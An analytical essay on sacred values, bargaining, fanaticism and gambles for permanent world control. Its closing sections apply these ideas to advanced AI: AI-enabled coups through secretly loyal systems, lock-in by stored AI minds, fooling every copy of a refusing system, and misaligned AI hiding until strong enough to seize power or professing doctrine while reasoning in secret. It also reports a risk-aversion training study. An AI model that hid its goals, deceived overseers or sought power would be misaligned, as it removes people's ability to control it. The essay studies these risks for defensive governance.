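- Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank, and there will be two states.
- Israel does the same, and the United States pays it a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
- Israel does the same, and the Palestinians give up their right of return, "which is sacred to them".

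The refugees considered three versions of a proposal to give up the right of return. The first included nothing else, the second added a billion dollars a year from the United States and the European Union, and in the third Israel would also give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

Offering money reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, but it increased anger, disgust and support for violence among absolutists. Offering absolutists a life free from war had the same effect. Among absolutists, symbolic concessions roughly halved the odds that students would feel intense anger or disgust and the odds that refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack. They also cut the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three quarters. The concessions had these effects without making people more confident that the deal would succeed.

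Someone with infinite stakes who was maximising expected value should ignore the billion dollars, which can't replace the land but doesn't make losing it any worse. The absolutists instead took offence at the money and softened in response to gestures that brought them nothing material. Ginges and colleagues conclude that the absolutists were following moral rules, including one against putting a price on the sacred. They add that sacred values need not be infinitely valuable, since people can weigh one against another.

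The deals were hypothetical, and anger in a survey may not predict what people would do if their leaders signed a treaty. The researchers also couldn't assign people at random to be absolutists, so some other difference between the groups might explain why they reacted differently to money.

Some leaders spoke in similar terms. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told the researchers that if Israel apologised for the Palestinian "tragedy in 1948", the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state. But gestures may not be enough for everyone. *What Sustains Wars* quotes Ramadan Shallah, then head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, as saying in 2009 that he would never accept Israel's existence.

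Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), reports that material offers also backfired among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. One of the issues was Iran's right to nuclear capability, which at first had no religious significance. This shows that values can become sacred without any doctrine of eternal reward, although the evidence comes from the same research team.

Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025), in *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, found more room for ordinary bargaining. In 2022 they asked 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis to rank possible peace deals. Each deal either kept or changed the existing arrangement on each of eight issues, which gives 256 combinations. Based on each population's average preferences, 55 of these were better than the status quo for both sides. The deal with the largest joint gains included freedom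 of movement, access to holy sites and an exchange of prisoners. Like all 55 deals, it also included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people.

Practical benefits therefore seem to help, at least alongside a symbolic concession. But the study assumes that people can trade one issue against another, so it doesn't directly test the backlash. A deal that is acceptable on average may also still enrage a violent minority. A quarter of the Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw. Violence also reduced the number of deals acceptable to both sides. Palestinians and Israelis who did not know a victim of the conflict had 99 acceptable deals in common, but the number fell below 30 for Israelis who had been victims or knew one. The survey took place before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war that followed.

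### Why Homesteaders and Expanders make good trading partners

When groups want different things, a deal can benefit them much more than avoiding a war would by itself. In Forethought's main example, most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both groups get almost everything they want.

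The earlier curves show how much it matters which groups are paired. Suppose two groups would have even odds in a war for the reachable universe, and fighting would reduce each group's payoff by 0.1. A deal could guarantee the Homesteaders a tenth of the universe, including the Earth, and leave the Expanders the rest, mostly distant galaxies.

| Groups | Value of war to each | Division under the deal | Value of the deal |
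|---|---|---|---|
| Homesteaders and Expanders | 0.40 | 10% and 90% | 0.99 and 0.90 |
| Two groups of Expanders | 0.40 | 50% each | 0.50 each |
| Two groups of Homesteaders | 0.40 | 50% each | almost 1 each |

Under the deal, the Homesteaders and the Expanders each get more than double what they could expect from war, while two groups of Expanders would gain only what the fighting would have destroyed. Both groups would prefer the deal to war if the Homesteaders received anything from about 1 to 60 per cent. The two groups may haggle over the figure, but the Homesteaders have little reason to hold out for more than a tenth.

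Forethought expects two groups with linear views who care about the distant future to gain little from trade unless they can find a hybrid good that serves both groups' aims at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom, for example, might create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Similar values can make such a compromise harder. Two people who think worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

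Groups with different aims may still agree on something that none of them values most. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that people could gain a lot by pooling resources for such things. Suppose a hundred groups each value a unit of resources at 1 if they spend it on their own project, and at 0.05 if anyone spends it on preventing cruelty. No group acting alone would spend resources on prevention. But if each contributes one unit, every group gives up 1 and gains 5. With only two groups, the same agreement would leave each worse off, since each would give up 1 and gain 0.1.

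The best trades still need satiable partners, and there may be fewer of them in future. Forethought suggests that further moral reflection could lead more people to hold linear views. Great wealth could have a similar effect, because people who have satisfied their other wants may spend the rest on the goals whose returns diminish most slowly.

The Homesteaders also need to know that their tenth is safe. The deal gives the Expanders nine times as many resources, which they could later use to seize the rest. Taking the last tenth would increase the Expanders' resources by only about 11 per cent, so they should not risk everything for it unless they have more than a 90 per cent chance of winning, but their advantage might give them that chance. Powell identifies the same problem in disputes over territory that affects the balance of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Forethought thinks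 superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, but somebody would have to build institutions that both groups trusted to enforce them.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people an incentive to threaten whatever the other side cares about. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed.

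Anyone who places unlimited weight on preventing some harm is especially vulnerable to threats. If Bob thought the suffering Alice threatened to cause was infinitely bad, he might give up everything he owned to prevent it, even if she probably wouldn't carry out the threat. He could adopt a policy of never giving in, but then he would have to accept the suffering if she did carry it out. The fanaticism essay adds that fanatics' threats are more believable, which gives them an advantage over more scrupulous opponents.

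Forethought warns that threats could destroy most of the value of a future built on trade, even if carrying them out used only a small share of resources. On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones, and some may take fewer resources to produce. People with good values could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would solve the problem, but groups that gain from making threats might refuse to join it.

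## Whether competition favours those who gamble for permanent control

If some groups stay outside every treaty, one of them may eventually impose its values on everyone else. According to the selection claim, that group is disproportionately likely to be one that claims unlimited stakes. But a group must both try for permanent control and succeed, and the traits that make it keen to try may also make it likely to fail.

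In a hypothetical set of 1,000 groups, 100 have unlimited stakes. Thirty of these bid for permanent control and a tenth of their bids succeed, which gives three victories on average. Only 27 of the other 900 groups (3 per cent) bid, but a fifth of their bids succeed, which gives 5.4 victories on average. The groups with unlimited stakes are a tenth of the total and nine in ten of their bids fail, yet they account for about 36 per cent of the victories. Because only one group can control the whole world, these figures are best read as chances across many possible histories.

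In general, the odds are the product of three ratios, which compare the first kind of group with the second by their number, how often each group tries, and how often a try succeeds. In the example, that is 1/9 × 10 × 1/2, or odds of 5 to 9.

| Attempts, compared with other groups | Success per attempt, compared with other groups | Share of lock-ins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | the same | 53% |
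| 10 times as many | half | 36% |
| 10 times as many | a twentieth | 5% |
| twice as many | one and a half times | 25% |
| twice as many | half | 10% |

The answer depends heavily on both ratios, and nobody has measured either. In the last row, groups with unlimited stakes win in exact proportion to their numbers.

A group that loses many of its bids can still be more likely to gain control than one that rarely loses. Suppose each group gets one opportunity, and its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Expanders with a safe tenth will bid if the chance is above 10 per cent. They win only 55 per cent of their bids, but they bid so often that almost half of them gain control. Homesteaders wait for a 99 per cent chance, win nearly every bid and gain control about 1 per cent of the time. The Expanders' success rate is lower only because they also take poor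 opportunities, and this does not make them miss any good ones. They would gain control less often than the Homesteaders only if they had some further disadvantage, such as traits that spoil their odds or the loss of later opportunities after a defeat.

### How hard each side will fight

Groups also affect their odds by how much they put into the struggle. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of this in 1980. Two sides spend efforts x and y on a contest, and the first side wins with probability x / (x + y). Each unit of effort costs one unit of value, whether or not the side that spends it wins. If the first side values the prize at A, its expected gain is

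A × x / (x + y) − x

The first side values the prize at A and should increase its effort, x, until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one, which happens when A × y / (x + y)² = 1. The other side values the prize at B and should increase its effort, y, until B × x / (x + y)² = 1. Dividing one equation by the other gives x / y = A / B. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so the first side wins with probability A / (A + B). If it values the prize three times as much as its rival does, it wins 75 per cent of the time.

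When two sides compete for a prize that each values at 1, each spends 0.25. If one side's value rises to 3, its spending rises to 0.56 and its rival's falls to 0.19, because each unit the rival spends now gains it less. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, finds that the underdog spends less when the favourite, the side that already values the prize more, comes to want it even more, but that both sides spend more when the underdog comes to want it more.

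This is consistent with the earlier finding that caring a thousand times more doesn't change the risk a group will accept, because effort in Tullock's contest uses up something the group values separately, such as its members' comfort or lives. A movement has the advantage in that contest if its members value their own lives little compared with the cause, whether or not its stakes are unlimited.

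The advantage also depends on what the two sides are fighting over, because satiable groups have little reason to fight for more than they need but may fight hard to avoid losing everything. Suppose the Homesteaders and the Expanders would make equal sacrifices to go from nothing to complete success. In a contest for the nine tenths of the world that the Homesteaders don't need, the Expanders should win more than 99 per cent of the time, because the Homesteaders will hardly compete. But if the loser is left with nothing, the Homesteaders have as much at stake as the Expanders, and the odds are even.

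Tullock's model assumes that both sides can put in as much effort as they like. If the keener side is limited to 0.1 units, its rival's best reply is about 0.22, and the keener side's chance of winning falls from 75 to 32 per cent. The sides may also differ in how much each unit of effort achieves, one of the asymmetries that Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines. With no limit on effort, the odds are even if the less eager side is three times as effective.

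The formula for each side's chance of winning is a modelling choice. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that success might depend on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, and that this changes several results. Under Tullock's formula, a side that makes no effort is certain to lose to an opponent who makes any, while under a difference formula it keeps some chance. If each unit of effort multiplies a side's odds by about 2.7, and the sides value the prize at 3 and 1 units of effort, neither gains enough from any effort to justify it, so both make none and each wins half the time.

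### Gambling more than once

A group that survives one gamble may face another. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets to make the money grow as fast as possible. If each bet has a 60 per cent chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, the gambler should stake 20 per cent of their money each time.

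| Share staked each round | Growth of average wealth per round | Median wealth after 100 rounds, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

Staking everything on every bet gives the highest average return, as in the double-or-nothing game that Cowen put to Bankman-Fried, but almost everyone who does so goes bankrupt. A group that maximises expected value and values each extra unit of resources equally will still do so. Kelly's bettor stakes less, as someone with diminishing returns would, so a long series of bets favours groups that act cautiously, whatever they value.

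The outcome depends on how many rounds are played. If 1,000 groups always stake everything and 1,000 stake a fifth of their wealth each round, with every group starting with one unit and betting independently, only about six of the groups that stake everything are left after ten rounds. But each of those has 1,024 units, and together they hold roughly four fifths of all the wealth. After twenty rounds, there is a 96 per cent chance that none of the groups that stake everything is left.

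Kelly's result favours cautious gamblers only if betting continues long enough for the lucky reckless ones to lose. Lock-in can end the betting while they are still ahead. If one of the six survivors could use its fortune after the tenth round to prevent further bets, a reckless group would rule permanently, despite the ruin of the other 994.

Caution also protects a group less when another group's victory can ruin it. Suppose twenty movements each make one bid for world control, one after another, and each bid has a 5 per cent chance of success. Nearly all will fail, but there is a 64 per cent chance that one succeeds. If one does, a group that never gambled loses its share along with those that gambled and failed. In reality the chance would probably change from one bid to the next, since each failure warns the defenders but may also weaken them.

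Rational Expanders would pass up a bid above their threshold if they expected a better chance later. A movement with a 15 per cent chance of success today and a 60 per cent chance in a generation should wait, unless it thinks a rival will win in the meantime. Several such movements could therefore push each other into early bids that none of them would have made alone.

### What patience can win without a gamble

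Some groups could come to own most of the world's wealth without risking what they have. Suppose a patient group starts with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvests enough of its income to grow its share of the total by increasing its holdings 4 per cent a year, while everyone else spends more and their holdings grow by 2 per cent. After about 237 years, the patient group would own half of the world's wealth.

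Groups that care equally about all future centuries have a strong reason to save like this, especially if their wants are large. The Homesteaders have much less reason to save once their tenth is secure. Competition may therefore favour people with unlimited stakes even if nobody fights. But the patient group has to keep both its property and its values for more than two centuries. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that its heirs abandon the cause or a government confiscates the fund, its chance of lasting that long is about 9 per cent.

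Populations can grow in the same way. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people, and that the gap is widening as birth rates fall. The Amish, who seek no power over anyone else, double their numbers about every twenty years. This growth would matter on a world scale only if their families stayed large and their children remained Amish.

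A group that expects to grow has more to lose from an early gamble. Patience can therefore conflict with a willingness to make risky bids for control, even though both may come from the same concern for the distant future.

### Strengths and handicaps of fanatical movements

In their essay on ideological fanaticism, Althaus and co-authors list factors that help and hinder fanatics in competition with others. These factors apply to movements with unlimited stakes only if those movements are also fanatical.

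Fanatics' clearest strength is devotion, because people who will die for a cause are easier to coordinate than self-interested opponents. According to the essay, most fanatics who gained power did so through coups or revolutions, as Lenin, Mao and the leaders of the Iranian Revolution did. Hitler is a partial exception, since his 1923 coup failed and he later became chancellor legally, but he then used terror to dismantle democracy. The essay nevertheless suggests that fanatical and malevolent people may be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt coups, because ambition also motivates many people to try. That difference would be much smaller than the tenfold one in the example of 1,000 groups.

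Fanatics also have fewer moral limits. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme, and Iran used child soldiers in human wave attacks during its war with Iraq. But cruelty often gains nothing. Althaus and co-authors conclude that Nazi and Japanese experiments on prisoners brought no large advantage. Radical aims don't always lead to brutal methods either. *Extremism and Terrorism* uses data on rebels' aims from 1970 to 2013 and measures extremism by how far a group's goals are from the status quo. Rebels who wanted to change the state's ideology or transform the balance of power between identity groups were more likely to use terrorism, but some other extreme goals were not linked to it.

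Long horizons are a more doubtful advantage. Autocrats don't face regular elections, which may let them plan further ahead, and North Korea has worked on nuclear weapons for decades while many of its people went hungry. The essay estimates that the country spends about a quarter of its national income on its armed forces and nuclear programme. But the essay also describes Hitler and Mao as rather impatient in practice, despite their grand visions.

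Fanatics' most important handicap may be the number of enemies they make. They tend to regard both rival fanatics and moderates as evil, which leaves them with few allies. Stalin and Hitler cooperated for almost two years, but Hitler then broke their pact and ended up fighting the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States at once. By one estimate, liberal democracies control about 75 per cent of the world's economic output, while the three states classed as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have about 0.5 per cent. In terms of Tullock's contest, these states may want victory more than anyone else, but they have very little to spend on it.

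Dogma also leads to bad information and drives away talent. The Nazis' hostility to "Jewish physics" held back their nuclear research, and many of the scientists they drove out went to work for their enemies. But fanatical regimes can allow practical thinking where they need it most. Nazi Germany built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons, partly with stolen designs. A regime can also slow the loss of talent by closing its borders.

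Most of these handicaps take years or decades to do their damage, as allies drift away and research falls behind, while devotion and ruthlessness help immediately. A fanatical movement therefore has its best chance where a short struggle decides everything, and its prospects get worse the longer the losers can keep competing.

### Radical rebels in civil wars

Rebels have won nearly a quarter of civil wars since 1945, according to *When Rebels Win* (Thaler, 2026). If radical aims helped rebels win, we might expect the most ideological rebels to win more often than the rest.

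In *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2025) tested this on the revolutionary socialist rebels of the Cold War. These groups were unusually well organised. Parties ran their armies, political officers served alongside military commanders, and many set up literacy classes and health services in the areas they held. Their wars lasted longer than other civil wars and killed more people in battle, and foreign aid alone does not account for this. Yet these rebels were no more likely than others to win, which surprised Balcells and Kalyvas.

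Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that the rebels frightened governments into an equally powerful response. Tullock's contest shows how this could work. If a movement triples the value it places on winning, and its promise to abolish the old order triples the value the government places on survival, both sides spend three times as much. The war gets worse, but each side's odds of winning stay the same. A rebel group that wanted only a change of president would have given the government's supporters less reason to fight to the end.

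The same research casts some doubt on the idea that radicals can't form coalitions. Rival revolutionary socialist groups were more likely to ally with each other than any other pairs of rebel groups, including pairs from the same ethnic group. Their shared aim of world revolution and their common enemies apparently mattered more than their many quarrels over doctrine.

### How long revolutionary regimes last

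Radicals who do win power tend to keep it. Since 1900, twenty authoritarian regimes have come out of violent social revolutions, in which a mass movement overthrew the old government and then tried to remake society. Of these, 71 per cent lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of other authoritarian regimes. These figures imply a yearly risk of collapse of about 1.1 per cent for the revolutionary regimes and 5.4 per cent for the others.

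Their early recklessness may have helped some of them to last. New revolutionary governments are usually weak, but many seized property, attacked established religions or tried to spread revolution abroad, which made powerful enemies. Seventeen of the twenty revolutions led to civil or foreign war. Foreign armies soon destroyed the Hungarian Soviet Republic of 1919, the Khmer Rouge and the first Taliban government. The regimes that survived came out of the fighting with loyal armies and united leaders, and had usually crushed their rivals. Governments that backed away from confrontation often had weaker foundations. Soldiers overthrew Bolivia's after 12 years and Guinea-Bissau's after 25.

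The comparison covers regimes that seem to have gambled and won, and leaves out every revolutionary movement that never took power. It also leaves out Nazi Germany and Fascist Italy, which came to power through existing institutions and lasted only 12 and 21 years. Twenty cases are too few to tell how much of the survivors' strength came from ideology, from war, and from the size of countries such as Russia and China.

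Even a yearly risk of 1.1 per cent gives an average life of only about 90 years, which is long for a dictatorship but far short of lock-in. The regimes also often outlasted their original aims. Communist parties still govern China and Vietnam, but both countries now have large private sectors and stock exchanges. Mexico's revolutionary regime lasted until 2000, by which time it had privatised hundreds of state companies. The founders might have regarded these changes as defeat through value drift, even though their parties kept power for decades.

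### Strict churches and movements that softened

Demanding religions can also do surprisingly well. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) argues that rational people may join groups with burdensome and seemingly pointless rules because the rules keep out free riders.

Strictness can make a group better for its members while making it smaller and weaker in the world. A church might have 50 members who each give ten hours a week and another 50 who each give two, for an average of six hours. Everyone benefits from a higher average. If the church bans alcohol and requires odd clothes, the less committed half may leave. The average then rises to ten hours, so those who remain belong to a livelier church, but the total falls from 600 hours to 500.

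Hanson and Xiang studied Protestant denominations, most of them based in the United States or Britain, and found that stricter ones were present in more countries, after allowing for differences between the countries. Denominations, especially strict ones, were less likely to operate where governments spent more on welfare. That fits Iannaccone's theory if people join strict churches partly for the help members give each other. But a survey of American congregations in 2000 gives only limited support to the idea that strict churches are more likely to grow. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* (2014) explores Iannaccone's own suggestion that strictness helps only up to a point.

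This research is about what a group demands of its members, and none of it measures how much people value salvation. Strictness doesn't depend on the promised reward, since a strict church could worship a god who offers no afterlife and a lax one could promise eternal bliss to everybody. What a group demands of its members may also have little to do with how much of the world it wants.

Some movements lasted because they gave up their most radical aims. After the fall of Münster, the Dutch preacher Menno Simons gathered many of the surviving Anabaptists into a pacifist church, and his followers, the Mennonites, still exist. The Mormon Church officially gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was seizing its property, and now reports more than 17 million members. Germany's Social Democrats dropped Marxism from their programme in 1959 and led the government ten years later.

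Each movement survived by changing what it wanted, so its success was partly a defeat for its founders' values. Competition can favour an organisation without favouring the values it started with. These examples are also famous because they turned out well, and softening does not guarantee survival, as the Bolivian revolutionaries found.

### Leaders who claim stakes they don't believe in

If extreme doctrines bring organisational advantages, ambitious people have reason to adopt them without believing them. The political scientist Barbara Walter makes this argument in *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars* (2017), where she examines why jihadist groups attracted more recruits and money than moderate rebels after 2003, although most Muslims did not share their goals.

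Rebel leaders have to persuade people to risk their lives. Most offer money, safety or loot, all of which are expensive to provide. A leader who promises paradise can postpone the reward until after death, and one who threatens damnation has a punishment that requires no resources and that nobody can escape. Claiming infinite stakes therefore lets a leader motivate an army at little expense, whether or not the leader believes the claim.

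A demanding creed also helps leaders choose loyal soldiers, because people who only want plunder are less likely to put up with the rules. It can also reassure a public that expects every new government to steal. Giving up luxuries in public is more convincing than promising to be honest, because it is a greater sacrifice for someone who wanted power for the sake of luxury. Walter thinks ordinary people may support extremists for this reason without sharing their beliefs. She expects the strategy to work best where many rebel groups compete and the law does little to restrain rulers.

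Competition also rewards leaders for sounding more extreme than their rivals. Political Violence at a Glance compares extreme ideology to a market niche, since few people who want to defend Islam will be excited about joining "the second most Islamic group". A moderate who wants those recruits has to claim higher stakes too, at least in speeches.

Islamic State's early leaders included religious zealots, disgruntled tribesmen and former members of Saddam Hussein's secular Baath party. Many of the foot soldiers knew little about the doctrine. Walter accepts that the strategy needs some true believers, who join while the movement is small and fight hard enough to make it look likely to win. Her theory covers religious rebels in civil wars, and she leaves open how far it applies elsewhere.

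Balcells and Kalyvas give reasons to take professed beliefs more seriously. The leaders of Marxist rebellions were often intellectuals who had adopted Marxism long before they took up arms, and most of those who won built socialist states. A leader who only wanted recruits could have dropped the doctrine after victory. It is unclear how much ideology helps rebels win. Among groups active between 1989 and 2011, those that recruited more through ideology than through material rewards were neither more nor less successful.

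Leaders who only pretend to believe make the selection claim harder to assess. In the example of 1,000 groups, movements with unlimited stakes won 36 per cent of the time. If half of those winners had such leaders, sincere believers would account for 18 per cent, but an observer who judged by speeches and slogans would still count 36 per cent.

A cynical founder can still leave believers in charge. If a movement teaches its doctrine in every school for fifty years, the next generation of leaders may sincerely believe what the founder only pretended to, and they will inherit the founder's army and police.

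## What follows for the governance of advanced AI

An army or police force is useful to a ruler only while its members obey. Russia's Provisional Government fell in 1917 partly because hardly any troops would fight for it. In August 1991, hardliners who tried to depose the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave up after elite soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police officers and officials, a small group could take power and keep it without winning over many people.

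Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing in a way that exposes it. The chance that nobody exposes the plot is less than 1 per cent. If it needs only 20 people, that chance is 82 per cent.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* summarises a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which describes two ways AI could let people stage a coup with fewer helpers. Developers could secretly make AI systems loyal to particular individuals before governments and companies start using them. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI capabilities most useful in a coup, such as hacking or military planning.

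The fanaticism essay adds that AI could make coups possible through clever manipulation, with little bloodshed. People who would never order a massacre might then be willing to attempt one of these coups. Fanatics would lose some of the advantage of being ready to kill and die, and a larger share of attempts might come from people who are merely ambitious.

AI could also make control last much longer. Suppose the Expanders have a safe hold on a tenth of the world that will last about a century, and winning everything would give them a million years. If they don't discount the future, they should try to win everything whenever their chance of success is above one in 100,000. If they discount it at 3 per cent a year, they would need at least a 7.5 per cent chance.

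But the same technology might make a treaty as durable as a conquest. The safe tenth would then also last a million years, and the patient Expanders' break-even probability would return to 10 per cent. So it matters a great deal whether people learn to lock in a fair division before they learn to lock in a victory.

The fourth quantity is the fear that someone else will move first. If a group thinks a rival will probably take everything, it values its safe share less. The table is based on the assumptions that a bid stops the rival from taking everything and that a failed bid leaves the group with nothing.

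| Chance that a rival takes everything | Break-even for Expanders with a tenth | Break-even for Homesteaders with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |

The Homesteaders would normally need to be nearly certain of success before risking everything, but fear makes them willing to do so at even odds. A race to build powerful AI could therefore start a struggle for control among groups that would all have been content with a share.

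### How AI could make control permanent

Finnveden and colleagues divide the technical problem of lock-in into preserving a set of goals, carrying them out and preventing disruption. A constitution preserves only words, and later generations have to decide what the words mean. An institution with advanced AI could instead store whole artificial minds and ask them to judge new situations. Digital error correction would keep the copies exact, and storing them in many places would protect them from local accidents.

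The institution would use AI systems to carry out the goals, where past rulers had to use people with wishes of their own. It could test these systems in simulated emergencies and perhaps read their thoughts. Because the systems might still change as they learned from experience, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values for each important decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them discuss the question or vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, a majority would have drifted only about three times in 10,000. Voting would not help against a flaw that all the copies shared.

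An institution that already dominated the world would find it easiest to prevent disruption. It could keep spare copies of everything it needed, and energy sources that would still work if a disaster blocked out the sun. It would have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless it met a stronger alien civilisation.

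This conclusion assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. A group that had just captured one government would be far less secure. It might face years of danger from other states. The fanaticism essay expects several powers to survive the arrival of transformative AI, citing a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that puts the chance at 74 per cent.

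Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers choose. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve this problem with enough time and effort, but warn that if they build ever more capable systems without solving it, the systems may end up in charge. Humanity, including anyone who had hoped to lock in a creed, would then lose control permanently.

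A dogmatic regime that forces its AI systems to agree with its doctrine may fall behind rivals whose systems seek the truth. The fanaticism essay suggests that the systems might solve this by professing the doctrine to their users while secretly reasoning from evidence. The rulers would then not know what the systems guarding their regime believed. A regime that halted technology to prevent value drift also might not learn how to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

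These doubts should make a sensible ruler hesitate, but they hardly restrain a patient Expander. Suppose lock-in has only a 10 per cent chance of working after a victory, and control otherwise lasts a century. The expected length of control is still about 100,000 years, so the break-even probability rises only from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. A group can also be wrong about the technology and risk everything for a permanence it could never have achieved.

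Lock-in might even happen without anyone gambling to bring it about. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might settle by default if people stopped dying of old age, technology stopped producing upheavals, and AI systems served every goal equally well. In that case, measures against coups would not prevent lock-in, and the outcome would depend on how widely people had shared power beforehand.

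### Checks, guarantees and expiry dates

Inspectors cannot measure how much more someone values controlling the whole world than controlling a tenth of it. The most useful safeguards therefore change what everyone, whatever their beliefs, stands to gain or lose by gambling for total control.

Dividing control of AI lowers the odds that a bid succeeds. The 2025 coups report recommends giving more people access to powerful capabilities, auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, protecting them better against theft and publishing the rules they follow. But wider access also increases the number of people who can try. If one company has a 20 per cent chance of success and sharing its technology gives each of ten groups a 1 per cent chance, the total chance of success falls to just under 10 per cent, even if all ten try. If each group has a 3 per cent chance, the total rises to 26 per cent.

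Governments can also restrict the advanced chips needed to train and run AI. Althaus and co-authors favour such limits to keep powerful AI from fanatical regimes, and compare them to the uranium controls that have helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. They acknowledge that export controls may heighten tensions. A government that fears its rivals are shutting it out has more reason to gamble. Somebody would also have to judge which regimes are dangerous, and an agency that could allocate all the world's computing power would be tempting to capture.

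Guaranteed shares and enforceable deals raise the value of not bidding. A larger share makes the Expanders more cautious but has little effect on the Homesteaders, who mainly need to trust the offer. If they think the offer has only an even chance of surviving, their threshold for bidding falls to 50 per cent. Negotiators of a treaty for both groups should therefore make small shares very secure before arguing about how to divide the rest.

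Expiry dates and regular reviews limit how long power lasts. A leader who receives emergency powers for two years gains much less than one who receives them forever, if someone can enforce the deadline. These limits work on people who stay within the law, and they give officials a clear date after which they should stop obeying the leader. The limits do little to deter a usurper who already controls the army.

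Expiry also conflicts with the wish for secure shares, since a guarantee that lapses every ten years offers little security. A settlement could address this by treating a group's protection differently from its power over others. For example, it could permanently protect the Homesteaders' right to live by their own customs while requiring regular renewal of anyone's authority to police the rest of the world.

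### AI systems that refuse to take part

Davidson and colleagues also propose designing AI systems to refuse to assist with coups, even when company executives or government officials ask them to. According to the fanaticism essay, training could include rules that take priority over such requests. Such a design would restore some of the protection that disobedient soldiers have provided. It would work equally well against a zealot, a cynic and a frightened moderate, because the system would judge the act without having to guess at anyone's ideology.

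AI systems would provide less varied protection against plotters than an army would, because soldiers can each decide for themselves, while 500 copies of one system may all make the same decision. If the system has a 10 per cent chance of being fooled, the plotters may have a 10 per cent chance of fooling every copy. Using systems from several developers would help if the same trick didn't work on all of them.

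Deciding what counts as a coup is also hard. Requiring AI systems to follow the law, which has been proposed because coups are illegal by definition, might not stop power grabs that appear legal. Presidents who try to outstay their term limits usually look for a legal way to do it, and the Enabling Act of 1933 looked legal too, so a strictly law-abiding system might have drafted it. The same system might also refuse to help citizens remove a dictator.

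A broader rule could require the system to consider whether someone is gaining power that elections, courts and a free press can no longer check. That would catch more slow seizures of power, but it would rely more on the system's political judgement, which its developers would have more room to shape. People who control a system can also retrain it, so its refusal to help seize power is most reliable where outsiders can check which version is running and what its developers have trained it to do.

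### Training AI systems to dislike gambles

AI systems might also try to seize power for themselves. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes, in effect, making these systems Homesteaders. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers didn't intend, would then prefer a reliable wage to a risky rebellion. As calculated earlier, that wage could be as little as ten cents a day.

The essay presents paying AI systems as an extra safeguard in case other alignment methods fail. To learn a system's real goals, developers could give it money and watch what it buys. They could also pay it to do safety research, with part of the payment due years later, when people can judge the work.

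Developers would have to avoid making a system too risk-averse as well as not risk-averse enough. Suppose a system can cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it. The system in the essay's main example would cooperate. A much more risk-averse system would steal the $10, because it gives almost all the weight to getting something rather than nothing.

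The most serious objection is that no wage will satisfy a system that is more confident of winning than of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that this may be true of extremely powerful systems, but argues that weaker ones will come first and will know that an apparent chance to escape may be a test. Deals with these weaker systems could produce research that helps align their successors.

This makes the proposal a way to gain time. A cautious system that is not yet strong enough may also wait and stay hidden. A reckless one might try too early, fail and give people clear evidence of the danger. But hoping for a failed attempt means accepting some risk of a successful one. People can also learn a good deal from a cautious system that takes the money.

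#### Does the caution survive higher stakes?

Developers can't safely train a system by offering it real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it stays cautious about enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The researchers trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then offered it imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy.

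Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2 per cent of the time when the stakes were astronomical. After training on worked examples of cautious choices, it did so about 70 per cent of the time. The rate was 52 per cent with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent with adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs.

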